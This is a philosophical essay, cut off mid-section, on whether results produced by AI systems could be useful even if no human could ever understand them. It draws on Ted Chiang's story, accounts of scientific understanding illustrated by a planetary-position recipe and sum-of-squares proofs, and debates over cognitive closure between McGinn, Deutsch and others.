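# Can a result be useful if no human can ever understand it?

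## The question and the argument

People often act on results they cannot explain. They take drugs whose mechanisms nobody has worked out, or rely on calculations no one could redo by hand. A harder question is whether a result could be useful if no human could ever learn why it holds, even with unlimited time and help. This was once a question for philosophy and science fiction, but AI systems that produce proofs, designs and predictions faster than anyone can study them have made it a practical one.

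Ted Chiang explored this question in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story published in *Nature* on 1 June 2000. As Black Gate notes, Chiang retitled it for his 2002 collection *Stories of Your Life and Others*. The story poses as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy when they were embryos, now dominate research and share their findings through a neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Humans get translations that baffle even the best readers among them. Human scientists have therefore become interpreters. Some decipher metahuman papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. A few observe metahuman laboratories from afar, using a portable metahuman neutrino detector that none of them can explain.

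Nobody in the story denies that metahuman science has benefited people. Its scientists disagree about whether interpreting that science is worth the effort, and Chiang gives them mixed evidence. Experiments have confirmed a human interpretation of some ten-year-old metahuman papers on histocompatibility genetics (the genetics of which tissues a body will accept), so humans did come to understand that work, a decade late. They still don't understand the detector, and Chiang does not say whether they ever will.

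The milder situation is already common. In 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics*, a blog post about the story, a theoretical physicist describes computing the probabilities of particle collisions by a slow standard method, then searching the formulas for patterns that might lead to a shortcut. The physicists can prove some of these patterns, and they provisionally trust others that they see again and again. They have the correct formulas before they know why the formulas look as they do.

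AI changes the scale of this problem. Horgan reports in *The End of Insight* that the mathematician Steven Strogatz has warned for decades that mathematics is outrunning human comprehension, especially where machines help. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model. Many of them can be verified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that such a check can establish that a proof is correct without any human understanding it. In September 2026 OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, nobody was known to have read that proof in full.

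Others expect the same in the natural sciences, though this is conjecture. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a future in which scientists have models that predict experiments with extraordinary accuracy but that no human can truly understand. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility of new mathematics that AI agents could pass to one another but not explain to people.

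### Kinds of result

Much depends on whether the AI system produces an answer, a proof, a design or a procedure. An answer is the simplest. It might be the value of a quantity, a forecast, or a yes or no, and anyone who understood the question can act on it. A proof is an argument that some statement is true, and people may understand the statement but not the argument. A design describes something to build, such as a molecule or a machine. A procedure, such as a recipe or a course of treatment, lists steps to carry out. People can know what a design or procedure is for and how to use it without knowing why it works.

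A theory is harder to use without understanding it, because using it means applying its concepts and general claims to new cases. If only a machine can apply them, people receive a series of answers but not the theory itself.

"Result" here covers all of these. Using a result means benefiting from acting on it, whether or not one knows why it works. Checking it means getting good evidence that it is correct or works, by a test, a trial or a mechanical verification. Understanding it means grasping why it holds or works, and people show this by explaining it, extending it, adapting it and repairing it when it fails. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish checking from understanding in nearly the same way. They call a finding "verified" when someone has checked it by methods that the scientific community accepts, and "understood" when members of that community can also explain, defend and contest it.

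### Three strengths of "beyond comprehension"

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman asked in Slate in 2013 what would follow if there were discoveries "that no human being can ever understand". He thought it quite possible that machines would one day produce them, and said that they had already come close. One example was Eureqa, a program that searches data for equations and had found some that no one really understood. The other was a group of computer proofs that no one person understood from end to end. Neither example shows that people could never understand the results.

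The computer proofs are cases where *no single person* understands the whole. That is the weakest sense of "no human can ever understand it", and arguably not a failure of human understanding at all, because different members of a community can understand different parts. Heidari and Mohseni accept this as real understanding, provided that people in the community do between them understand the parts and that the community as a whole can check and contest the claim.

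Like much of science at some stage, Eureqa's equations were *not yet understood*. Nobody could explain why they fitted the data, but there was no known reason why someone couldn't work it out later.

A result is *permanently incomprehensible* only if there is something in it to understand and no human could ever understand it, whatever time, teaching or tools they had. The first condition excludes trivial examples. A list of random digits can be very useful, for example in encryption, but there is nothing to understand about why the seventh digit is a 4.

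The word "tools" in that definition is ambiguous. Pencils and computers plainly count. But Chiang's narrator hopes for a therapy that would upgrade an adult mind, step by step, to the metahuman level. If a person upgraded this way came to understand the neutrino detector, would a human have understood it? If so, it is much harder to show that no human could ever understand a result, since people might remove almost any limit of the brain.

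### The argument for useful results that nobody can ever understand

The argument below is a reconstruction. Several writers give parts of it, and most of them go from those parts to the conclusion without stating the steps in between.

1. People can use a result without understanding it.
2. People can check a result without understanding it.
3. AI systems could produce results that no human could ever understand.
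4. People could use and check some of those results.

So some results would be both valuable and permanently incomprehensible.

The claims about use and checking have good support. Heidari and Mohseni give the example of lithium, which doctors still prescribe without a complete account of how it works. Their paper opens with an imagined oracle that returns correct answers without reasons, and they write, "Most of us would use its answers, and we should." The mathematician Doron Zeilberger goes further in *Opinion 84*. He considers it hopeless to try following computer-generated mathematics step by step, and he wants mathematicians to learn to trust the computer's output as a "black box", subject to plenty of quality-control tests.

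However, all of this supports only the weaker conclusion that some results are valuable while nobody understands them, which few people would dispute. Lithium helps patients even though its mechanism is not yet understood, but how long the mechanism may take to work out has no bearing on what humans could *ever* understand. Only premise 3 addresses that. If premise 3 fails, more examples of unexplained drugs will not restore the strong conclusion.

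People who argue that some proofs will always be beyond human understanding tend to prove less than they need to. Gamburd ranks proofs by how much of them a human mind has followed, and expects AI systems to reach a level where proofs are "not merely unread but unreadable", because training in mathematics rewards proofs that a proof checker accepts and gives no reward for legibility. That is a fair reason to expect very obscure proofs, but it does not show that they have no readable versions. Gamburd also counts a proof as unreadable if a mind could not fathom it in a single human life. Mathematicians have never had to finish a subject in one lifetime, and several generations with better tools might understand what one generation could not.

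Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, come closer to the strong claim. They ask whether large language models contain internal distinctions that match no adequate human concept, setting aside ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can grasp once presented. Researchers might locate such a distinction, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it represents. They treat the existence of such cases in trained models as an open empirical question. Their wording also shifts between concepts that people happen to lack and concepts that people could not acquire. People have gained new concepts before, so finding one they happen to lack would show that something is not yet understood. Only finding one they could not acquire would establish premise 3.

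It is not obvious what evidence could support premise 3. In a discussion that the user DragonGod began on LessWrong, an online forum, one participant asked what a human would observe if something were beyond all human grasp. Presumably one would see people try to understand it and fail, which is also what one sees when an explanation is merely hard to find. Repeated failure therefore cannot prove that no human will ever understand something, though a single success would disprove it. Support for premise 3 has to come from a general argument about human minds or about the size of the result, rather than from a list of unsolved puzzles.

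Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the strong claim requires a thought that no human could understand, "not in a billion years, not ever", and doubted that the answer matters for any practical purpose. It doesn't matter to a patient taking a pill, but it does matter to whoever must decide whether to keep paying people to look for the explanation, which is what Chiang's scientists argue about. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for work on understanding verified findings, and that money is well spent only on findings that humans can understand.

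Premise 4 also needs its own defence. There may be results people can use without understanding them, and results people can never understand, but the two groups might not overlap. Whatever keeps people from understanding a result could also keep them from seeing what it is good for. The computational biologist Matthew Carter claims in *The Legibility Problem* that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". Read strictly, this conflicts with his own example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken although nobody fully understands how it works. But he adds that legibility is a matter of degree, and on a looser reading he is probably right. People need to know what a drug treats, how to make it and how much to give, and can do without the rest. Premise 4 is then most plausible for designs with a recognisable purpose and for proofs of statements people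 already understand, and least plausible for theories.

### The opposing argument

Another argument reaches the opposite conclusion. It is also a reconstruction, and both its premises draw on the physicist David Deutsch.

- (A) Humans can understand whatever has an explanation.
- (B) A result that has no explanation is of little use.

So nothing very useful is permanently beyond human understanding.

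The reasoning is valid, since every result either has an explanation or has none. Claim A, which Deutsch defends in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, contradicts premise 3. If he is right, people can still use and check things they don't yet understand, but nothing is permanently beyond their understanding.

Claim B is separate and, as it stands, shakier. It draws on a thought experiment in *Opening Paragraphs*, an extract from Deutsch's book *The Fabric of Reality*, about a device that predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Deutsch argues that such a device could never replace explanatory theories. But a prediction that comes without an explanation may still have one, as lithium's effect on mood presumably does, so the thought experiment does not quite concern the results that claim B mentions. Deutsch's position is also milder than claim B, because he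 grants that the device would be very useful in many situations. The opposing argument may not need claim B, since claim A is enough if every useful result has some explanation, whether or not anyone has found it.

The two sides therefore disagree most sharply over whether anything that can be explained could remain forever beyond human understanding, and less sharply over how useful an unexplained result can be.

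### Four questions for any example

Examples from medicine, mathematics, engineering and games fill the literature on both sides, and it is easy to take one for more than it is worth. Four questions help to place each of them:

- Who used the result?
- How did they check it?
- Who understands it now?
- What stood in the way of understanding it: missing data, sheer size or missing concepts?

An example with real users and a real check supports the claims that people can use and check results they do not understand. If someone understands the result today, it was not permanently incomprehensible, even if it baffled people for a long time. If nobody does, what matters most is why. If data is missing, the example gives little support to the claim that no human can ever understand the result, because someone may yet collect the data. If the result is too large to understand, the example supports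 that claim only if no shorter version exists and dividing the work among people would not help. If people lack the necessary concepts, it supports the claim only if they could not come to form them.

Chiang's neutrino detector illustrates these questions. Human scientists use it to study a particle collider under the Gobi Desert. Chiang mentions no independent check, and his scientists dispute what the detector's readings of the collider mean. No human understands how the detector works. The obstacle seems to be missing concepts, because metahuman ideas travel by a link that human brains cannot use. But the people who deciphered the papers on histocompatibility overcame the same barrier.

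## Using a result and understanding it

The human scientists in Chiang's story can switch on the neutrino detector and take readings from it, but they clearly lack something. Philosophers disagree about what they lack. Their answers are easier to compare using an example in which one person understands a result and another only uses it.

### A recipe for finding the planets

It takes only arithmetic and a little trigonometry to work out where Mars will be on a given night. *Low-precision formulae for planetary positions* offers formulas for the Sun, Moon and planets that people can run on a hand calculator, accurate to about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree). *How to compute planetary positions* sets out a similar recipe. First the user turns the date into a number of days, counting from the start of 2000. For day D of month m in year y, the number is

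d = 367y − ⌊7(y + ⌊(m + 9)/12⌋)/4⌋ + ⌊275m/9⌋ + D − 730530

where the half-brackets mean that one drops whatever comes after the decimal point. The user then puts d into short expressions for the planet's orbital elements, which are the numbers that describe the size, shape and tilt of its orbit and where the planet is on it. Some trigonometry turns those into a direction in the sky.

A woman who has learned all of this by heart but knows no astronomy can use the recipe to work out where to point a telescope. She can also check it by looking, and after a few dozen clear nights she will have good evidence that it works.

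Her trouble starts with the recipe's limits. The formula for d holds only from March 1900 to February 2100. The elements for Uranus and Neptune are good for a few centuries at most. JPL's *Planetary Orbital Elements*, a comparable table, was fitted to 250 years of more exact positions. It matches the inner planets to within about 25 arcseconds, but Saturn only to within about 600, a sixth of a degree. To her these are three separate warnings that she has to take on trust.

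An astronomer knows that the first limit comes from the calendar and not from the planets. The formula gives every fourth year a 29 February, but in our calendar 1900 and 2100 have none. It gives 36,584 for 28 February 2100 and 36,586 for the next day, 1 March. From then on the count is a day too high, enough to misplace Mars by about half a degree along its orbit. The other two limits arise because planets pull on one another. A planet alone with the Sun would keep to almost the same ellipse for ever. The recipe absorbs the largest disturbances between Uranus and Neptune into their elements, which works only for a while. Jupiter also disturbs Saturn, in a way that elements changing at a steady rate cannot match closely.

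So the astronomer can repair the recipe (subtract 1 from d for dates between March 2100 and February 2200), add a correction for Jupiter's pull on Saturn, or adapt the method to a newly discovered comet. The woman who memorised the recipe can do these things only if somebody gives her another one.

### Three accounts of the difference

One answer is that the astronomer has a theory she can reason with. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2003) argue that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. By their criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise, in qualitative terms, what characteristically follows from it without doing an exact calculation. The astronomer can say at once that a planet speeds up as it approaches the Sun. The memoriser would have to work out a series of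 positions and compare them to find this out.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts this criterion for machine-assisted research because one can apply it by looking at what scientists can do with a new idea, without examining how they came by it.

The criterion is also relative to people and times. *Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses that, for de Regt, a theory's intelligibility depends partly on the skills of the scientists concerned, and standards can differ between communities. A review of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory might be intelligible in some other way. These points make it harder to establish that AI systems could produce results no human could ever understand. De Regt's criterion allows a theory to have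 several representations, and a theory that is opaque in its first notation may become intelligible in another. Anyone who claims that a theory is permanently incomprehensible has to rule out every reformulation and every skill that people might later acquire.

De Regt argues in *Scientific understanding truth or dare* that understanding doesn't require truth. If it did, he thinks, we might have to admit that we have no scientific understanding in many practical cases, or even in all of them. He would rather treat understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how something will behave. He comes quite close to counting the memoriser as someone who understands, since she can predict, but she has only steps and no intelligible theory. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* counts prediction as one criterion of understanding, and holds that a wider range of accurate predictions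 normally means better understanding, but that science also needs people who can explain what they know to others.

Alison Hills, who works mainly on ethics, holds that people who understand why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also reason from the cause to the effect and back, and do the same for similar cases. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, reports her example of a person who learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer. Even if this is true, the person may have no idea what to say when asked about fish or about animals kept in better conditions. The memoriser is in the same position if someone tells her that the recipe works poorly for Saturn because of Jupiter, and then asks whether she should expect the same trouble with Mercury.

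A third group of philosophers emphasizes how pieces of information are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), locates understanding in "the way in which an individual combines pieces of information into a unified body". Catherine Elgin argues that we cannot make sense of the great achievements of science and art if we think their only aim is knowledge, because their aim is often understanding. She too holds that people who grasp the connections can do things that others can't, such as apply what they know to new cases. On this view, the astronomer's advantage is that she knows which of the three warnings belong together.

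These accounts agree about the memoriser but disagree about some other cases. A skilled medieval astronomer, who believed that the planets moved on circles carried round by other circles, could foresee without calculation that Mars would at times appear to move backwards. De Regt's view allows that he understood something about the planets. Kvanvig requires the grasp to be accurate, which rules out at least the false parts of the astronomer's picture. The same question may arise if an AI system gives people a simplified and partly false explanation of one of its results. The explanation might help them predict what the result will do in familiar conditions, but fail when they try to extend or repair the result.

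Kvanvig is less strict about where an accurate grasp comes from. He imagines a reader whose dyslexia, by chance, turns every falsehood in a bad history of the Comanche into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could understand the subject, although it is hard to say that the reader knows anything about it. Grimm, Duncan Pritchard and Kareem Khalifa all find this implausible. If Kvanvig is right, someone could understand a result without having checked it, just as the memoriser checks without understanding. But even on his view a coherent picture still needs testing, because nobody could otherwise tell a lucky reader from an unlucky one.

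### Why being told is not enough

People can easily pass on knowledge by telling each other things. If a reliable person tells you that the next train leaves at 4:15, you now know it too. Myles Burnyeat, Linda Zagzebski and Hills all think understanding is different. Zagzebski argues that each person has to grasp things first hand. Hills argues that understanding is an ability, and people can't usually acquire an ability by being told about it.

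Grimm retells an example from Pritchard, with his own son in it. The family comes home to find their house burned down, and the fire chief tells the boy that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy now seems to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why it happened.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding is so hard to pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Grimm in which you arrive late and say only "traffic", and I understand at once why. It also reports Kenneth Boyd's view that understanding can pass from one person to another when the hearer already has the right conceptual scaffolding. Boyd also replies to Zagzebski that belief is just as first-hand as grasping. Nobody can believe something for me, yet people still pass on knowledge.

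I think Boyd's point about scaffolding is the useful one here.

 

If the memoriser already has the idea of gravity, being told that Saturn strays because Jupiter pulls on it may be all she needs. Otherwise, she can only repeat the sentence. An AI system could likewise give people a true sentence about why its result holds, and they could learn it without understanding the result. Whether they could ever understand more depends on whether humans could be taught the background ideas they lack. Anyone who claims that a result is permanently incomprehensible is denying that they could.

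Another objection is that understanding is just more knowledge. Peter Lipton held that moving from knowing that something happened to understanding why takes "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". The burnt house seems to be a counterexample, because the boy knows the cause and still doesn't understand. Grimm defends Lipton by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. One is to accept a true sentence of the form "this happened because of that". The other is to see how the effect depends on the cause, and so how changing one would or would not change the other.

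He supports this with a parallel from arithmetic. Someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293. If they are told that this is a necessary truth, they know that too, but they still don't see that the sum could not have come out differently. Accepting more sentences on trust won't help them see it. Grimm thinks knowing a cause in the full sense also takes this kind of seeing, and that such knowledge does amount to understanding. The boy has only the sentence, and Grimm even wonders whether the boy grasps it well enough to believe it.

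Emily Sullivan reaches a related conclusion in *Understanding*, that understanding is not a practical skill like riding a bicycle. She accepts that understanding why something is so involves the ability to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions, but argues that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of abilities.

The larger argument depends little on who wins this dispute. Lipton's slogan makes it sound as if an AI system could always give someone understanding by supplying one more fact. Grimm's defence of the slogan corrects that impression, because the knowledge he has in mind takes more than accepting a sentence. Both sides can agree that the memoriser is missing something that a longer list of facts might not provide.

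### Understanding a proof

In mathematics there are no causes to know, at least in the ordinary sense, and a proof already gives a reason for every step. One might expect checking and understanding to coincide there. Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, shows that they don't, with a fact that Diophantus noticed in antiquity. The numbers 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product, 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². The same holds for any two such numbers, because

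(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone with school algebra can multiply out both sides and confirm that they match. That is a complete proof, but it doesn't seem to explain where the expression on the right comes from.

Avigad's second proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², so every sum of two squares is the norm of some Gaussian integer. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is again a sum of two squares. This explains where the expression on the right comes from, since ac − bd and ad + bc are the real and imaginary parts of (a + bi)(c + di). It also explains why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, so 65 = 4² + 7²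 = 8² + 1².

A reader of the first proof knows that the theorem is true, but a reader of the second can do more with it. Avigad takes mathematical understanding to be a set of such abilities to reason. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step and to find that proof and others like it. He quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most mathematicians want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, and feel that they have not understood a proof as long as the order seems arbitrary.

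Avigad treats concepts in the same way. When people say that a student understands the concept of a group (a basic structure in algebra), they credit the student with abilities such as giving the definition, recognising examples and applying theorems about groups. The list of abilities is not fixed, and people expect more of an expert than of a student.

This account deliberately leaves open whether the abilities belong to a student, a research community, a symbolic program or a neural network. So it makes sense to say that a machine understands a proof that no human ever could. Avigad's account also matters for checking proofs, because mathematicians normally judge an informal proof correct by understanding it, rather than by tracing a complete formal derivation, which would be far too long and fragile. When a proof assistant checks the derivation instead, mathematicians no longer need to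 understand the proof to judge it correct, though they can still try to understand it.

### Partial, shared and illusory understanding

So far the memoriser has understood nothing and the astronomer everything relevant, but most people are somewhere in between. If the memoriser runs the recipe for hundreds of dates, she will begin to notice patterns, and may correctly expect Mars to reverse direction at certain times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people can grasp how things depend on one another by manipulating them, before they can put any of it into words. On that view, using a result can be a first step towards understanding it. But the memoriser might also get stuck, with good expectations about the planets and no idea of gravity.

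Much the same could happen with a neural network trained on old positions of the planets. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* applies the accounts of de Regt and Hills to such networks and finds that the conditions for them to provide understanding in one important sense are hard to meet and usually not met in practice. It also argues that the networks can contribute to understanding in other senses.

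Understanding comes in degrees, so a claim that no human could ever understand a result should specify how much understanding it rules out. People might be able to predict when a machine's design will fail but never be able to fix the design. That would be a real limit on human understanding, though much smaller than total incomprehension. Examples in the literature rarely make clear whether they are meant to illustrate a partial limit like this or total incomprehension.

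People also often understand *what* a result means but not *why* it is true. Diophantus's fact about sums of squares is clear to people who have never seen either proof, and they can use it because they can tell from its meaning where it applies.

On an observatory's staff, one person may know the calendar arithmetic, another the gravitational theory and a third how to fit elements to observations. None of them could rebuild the recipe alone, but together they can explain and mend it, so they understand it as a group. Three people who had each only memorised one stage would produce the same positions but couldn't repair anything. Heidari and Mohseni take from Boyd the warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. Some members must understand their parts, and someone must understand how the parts fit together well enough to trace a fault from one to another.

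Once a team can include an AI system, it matters who is on the team. Suppose that the memoriser has an AI system that will extend, adapt and repair the recipe whenever she asks. Between them they have every ability on Hills's list. Heidari and Mohseni would still not count this as human understanding, because the grasp is in a system that cannot pass it on to people. In their view this differs from ordinary reliance on experts, because an expert is a member of the human community, whom others can question and hold to account. They also want the community to keep its skills, so that it does not depend wholly on one AI system. That is sensible, but it is partly a matter of policy. If the AI system could teach the memoriser gravity but hasn't, she does not yet understand the recipe, though she could understand all of it.

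Finally, people can feel that they understand when they don't. The psychologist Frank Keil found that many people think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedalling moves a bicycle, but are badly wrong. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, yet strongly affects which explanations people accept. A false sense of understanding is a particular danger when an AI system supplies a fluent explanation with its result. The remedy is to ask people a question that the explanation didn't answer. For example, someone who understands why Saturn strays should be able to say something sensible about Uranus.

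Physicists can explain and extend quantum mechanics even though they find it impossible to picture, so the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish two senses of understanding. People may still be able to explain, adapt and repair a result that will never feel natural to anyone.

The table sorts these abilities, with the planetary recipe as the example. Understanding lets a person expect a failure that checking can reveal only after it has happened or someone has tested for it.

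| Ability | With the planetary recipe | Shows |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the steps and act on the output | Point a telescope at Mars | Using |
| Compare the output with independent evidence | See whether Mars is there | Checking |
| Measure the size of the errors | Compare Saturn with more exact positions | Checking |
| Foresee the outcome roughly, without calculating | Expect a planet to speed up near the Sun | Understanding |
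| Explain why the result holds | Relate the orbit to gravity | Understanding |
| Say in advance where it will fail | Expect trouble where planets disturb each other | Understanding |
| Extend or adapt it to a new case | Find a newly discovered comet | Understanding |
| Repair it | Correct the day count after February 2100 | Understanding |

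## Whether some concepts are closed to human minds

The woman who memorised the planetary recipe could learn about gravity and then repair the recipe herself. A result would stay beyond human understanding for ever only if it depended on an idea that no human could be taught. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who has argued most fully that such ideas exist, calls this condition *cognitive closure*.

### The case for closure

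By McGinn's definition, a type of mind is closed to a theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to an understanding of that theory. Nobody in 1600 had the concept of an electron, but people were not closed to it, because they had the means to form it, which a dog lacks, and eventually did. Closure is relative to a type of mind, and the therapy in Chiang's story, which rebuilds a person's brain, would arguably produce a mind of another type. That person could come to understand the neutrino detector without showing that ordinary human minds were ever open to it.

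Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out three further requirements of McGinn's claim. First, the limit must lie in the mind. We can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe because of where we are, and a cleverer creature in the same place would see no further. Second, the limit must hold in principle, so failing to find a theory for lack of time or money doesn't count. Third, it must be complete, meaning that people could not produce a true theory of the matter at all.

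McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it gives rise to experience, but that we are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from forming a conception of it. He says much the same about free will, the self and several other old philosophical problems. He suggests this is because people understand a thing by breaking it down into basic elements and finding the laws by which they combine, as with a molecule. McGinn believes that conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this way, so our only method of understanding fails on them. This explanation is more useful than a bare claim of closure because it predicts which kind of theory we could not understand. But Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, call it speculative and find little connection between it and current cognitive science.

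Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people have not solved but could, from mysteries, which they could never solve. He argues that humans do science with a biological faculty, which must have limits like any other, and he considers this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. Jerry Fodor argues, without relying on biology, that any finite thinking system has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

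Fodor's argument applies to AI systems as much as to people. If it is sound, some thoughts are closed to AI systems too, and it gives no reason to expect their limits to differ from ours. An AI system could produce results that depend on concepts closed to humans only if it could grasp some of those concepts itself. AI systems may well be able to do so, given how differently people and machines learn, but showing this requires a further argument.

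Vlerick and Boudry also count Thomas Nagel among the pessimists, though they note that he does not share McGinn's conviction that a scientific answer exists. Pierucci and colleagues summarise his best-known example, the bat, as showing that objective knowledge about another organism can leave parts of its experience beyond human imagination. One can build an argument for closure on this. To understand a theory of how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, one would have to grasp what those experiences are like. Only a creature that could have the experiences can grasp what they are like, and humans can't have them, so humans can't understand the theory.

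The first step of this argument is the weak one. Someone blind from birth can learn how the eye and brain distinguish colours, work out which mixtures of light will look the same to a sighted person, and explain why some people confuse red with green. They lack something, but they can explain the theory, extend it and find mistakes in it. If understanding consists of abilities like those, we may be able to understand the theory of the bat's inner life even if that inner life is closed to us.

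The most persuasive evidence that some concepts are closed to human minds comes from other animals, which really are unable to grasp some concepts. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, there may be aspects of reality "beyond the capacity of our brains". Steven Pinker adds that evolution gives us reason to expect such limits, because natural selection favours economy and our ancestors needed only enough brainpower to survive and reproduce. Horgan agrees in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, calling Rees's view more scientific than the alternative. Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. Nicholas Rescher thinks that intelligent creatures could evolve only in an intelligible world, but that seems to show at most that they could understand the parts of the world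 they had to deal with.

A mind can be closed to a true theory, as a chimpanzee's is to the theory of electrons. It is harder to say whether human minds are also closed to some true theories, because humans, unlike chimpanzees, can write things down and ask what an electron is.

### Deutsch's dilemma

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answers Rees by considering two reasons our brains might be unable to understand something. If they lack only speed and memory, computers can supply those, though this depends on how large a result can get before computers no longer help. If they lack a capacity that no amount of automation could replace, Deutsch thinks this simply means that the world cannot be explained, a claim he considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural. He says that anyone willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have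 kept the myth of Persephone, the Greek goddess whose yearly return from the underworld was supposed to bring the spring.

Saying that no human can understand something is different from saying that it has no explanation. McGinn asserts the first about consciousness and expressly denies the second. Dogs can't understand electrons, but physics explains them, so something a species can't understand need not be supernatural or lack an explanation.

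Deutsch can get from one claim to the other if he adds that humans are universal explainers, able to understand whatever has an explanation. Then anything people could never understand would have no explanation. But Rees questions whether humans are universal explainers, so Deutsch can't use that premise against him without a separate argument for it.

Deutsch does have the beginnings of an argument, which starts from computation. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and he holds that the brain is already universal in this sense. It doesn't follow that people can understand whatever a program could. With enough paper, a patient clerk could carry out by hand every step of an AI system that had mastered some theory. Like the woman with the planetary recipe, the clerk would get correct outputs without knowing why they were correct. People also can't wipe and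 reload their brains the way a computer can load any program into its memory, and some of the built-in structure that Chomsky and Fodor describe might be impossible to remove.

Deutsch acknowledges that being a universal computer is different from being a universal explainer. He thinks other levels of universality could conceivably exist between an AI and a universal explainer. But he says the relevant abilities seem to have arrived in humans in a single jump, and he tentatively assumes that they always come together. Even if he is right, this concerns levels below the universal explainer. It assumes that the jump made humans universal explainers, which Rees doubts.

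Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is fairer as a warning about method. Someone can blame any failure to understand on the limits of the human mind, and learns nothing about the subject by doing so. In that respect, closure is as poor an explanation as the whim of a goddess. People would be foolish to give up on a problem because of closure, even though it could be true.

AI systems also change the comparison with Persephone. Nobody had independent evidence that the gods understood winter. If an AI system kept extending, adapting and repairing a result in situations nobody had prepared it for, people would have some reason to believe there was something to understand, even if none of them understood it.

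### Having a theory without grasping it

Much of the dispute about McGinn is over what "understand" means. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish representational closure, in which people would be unable to produce a true theory of something, from psychological closure, in which they would be unable to grasp the true theory intuitively. People can represent something accurately without being able to imagine it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. A mathematician can calculate how many edges and corners it has, and describe its symmetries, without being able to picture it.

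The two distinctions give four possible situations. People may have the true theory and grasp it, as most of us do with the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They may be unable to reach the true theory, and unable to grasp it even if someone "magically presented" it to them, as Vlerick and Boudry put it. McGinn believes this is our situation with consciousness. People may also be unable to reach the true theory but be comfortable with a false one, as McGinn would say of philosophers who think they have solved the problem of consciousness. Finally, people may have the true theory but be unable to grasp it.

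Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn overlooks this last possibility. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bewilderment. He writes that the head spins, that no model suggests itself, and that the emergence of consciousness from matter is "numbingly difficult to make sense of". This bears on whether people could intuitively grasp the answer, but doesn't show that they could never find it. Physicists found quantum mechanics, which allows a particle to be in a superposition of two locations, and they use it with great accuracy although it makes intuitive sense to almost nobody. McGinn himself accepts that people have access to the strange theories of modern physics. Conversely, Aristotle's physics made intuitive sense but was false.

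This reply damages McGinn's case, but it helps the argument that a result could be useful and permanently incomprehensible, because that argument needs a true theory that people have but cannot grasp. Vlerick and Boudry were thinking of theories that humans work out for themselves, where it's natural to assume that anyone who can produce a theory can also do a good deal with it. That assumption no longer applies if the theory comes from an AI system, which could do what they imagined as magic and give people a theory they could never have produced. People might then use and check the theory while still being unable to grasp it.

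However, the quantum example shows only that a theory can be true, useful and permanently strange, not that it can be permanently incomprehensible. Physicists can't picture quantum mechanics, but they can explain and extend it, so they understand it in the sense that matters here. Vlerick and Boudry agree, since their own account of representational understanding asks for a coherent network of ideas that fits the facts, and physicists have that, even though they lack a feeling of familiarity. A theory from an AI system might leave people much worse off. They might have the text, run it on a computer and confirm its predictions, yet be unable to explain or extend any of it. Such a theory would be permanently incomprehensible if no amount of teaching could help.

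Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have shown only that McGinn's argument for closure fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

### How far people can extend their minds

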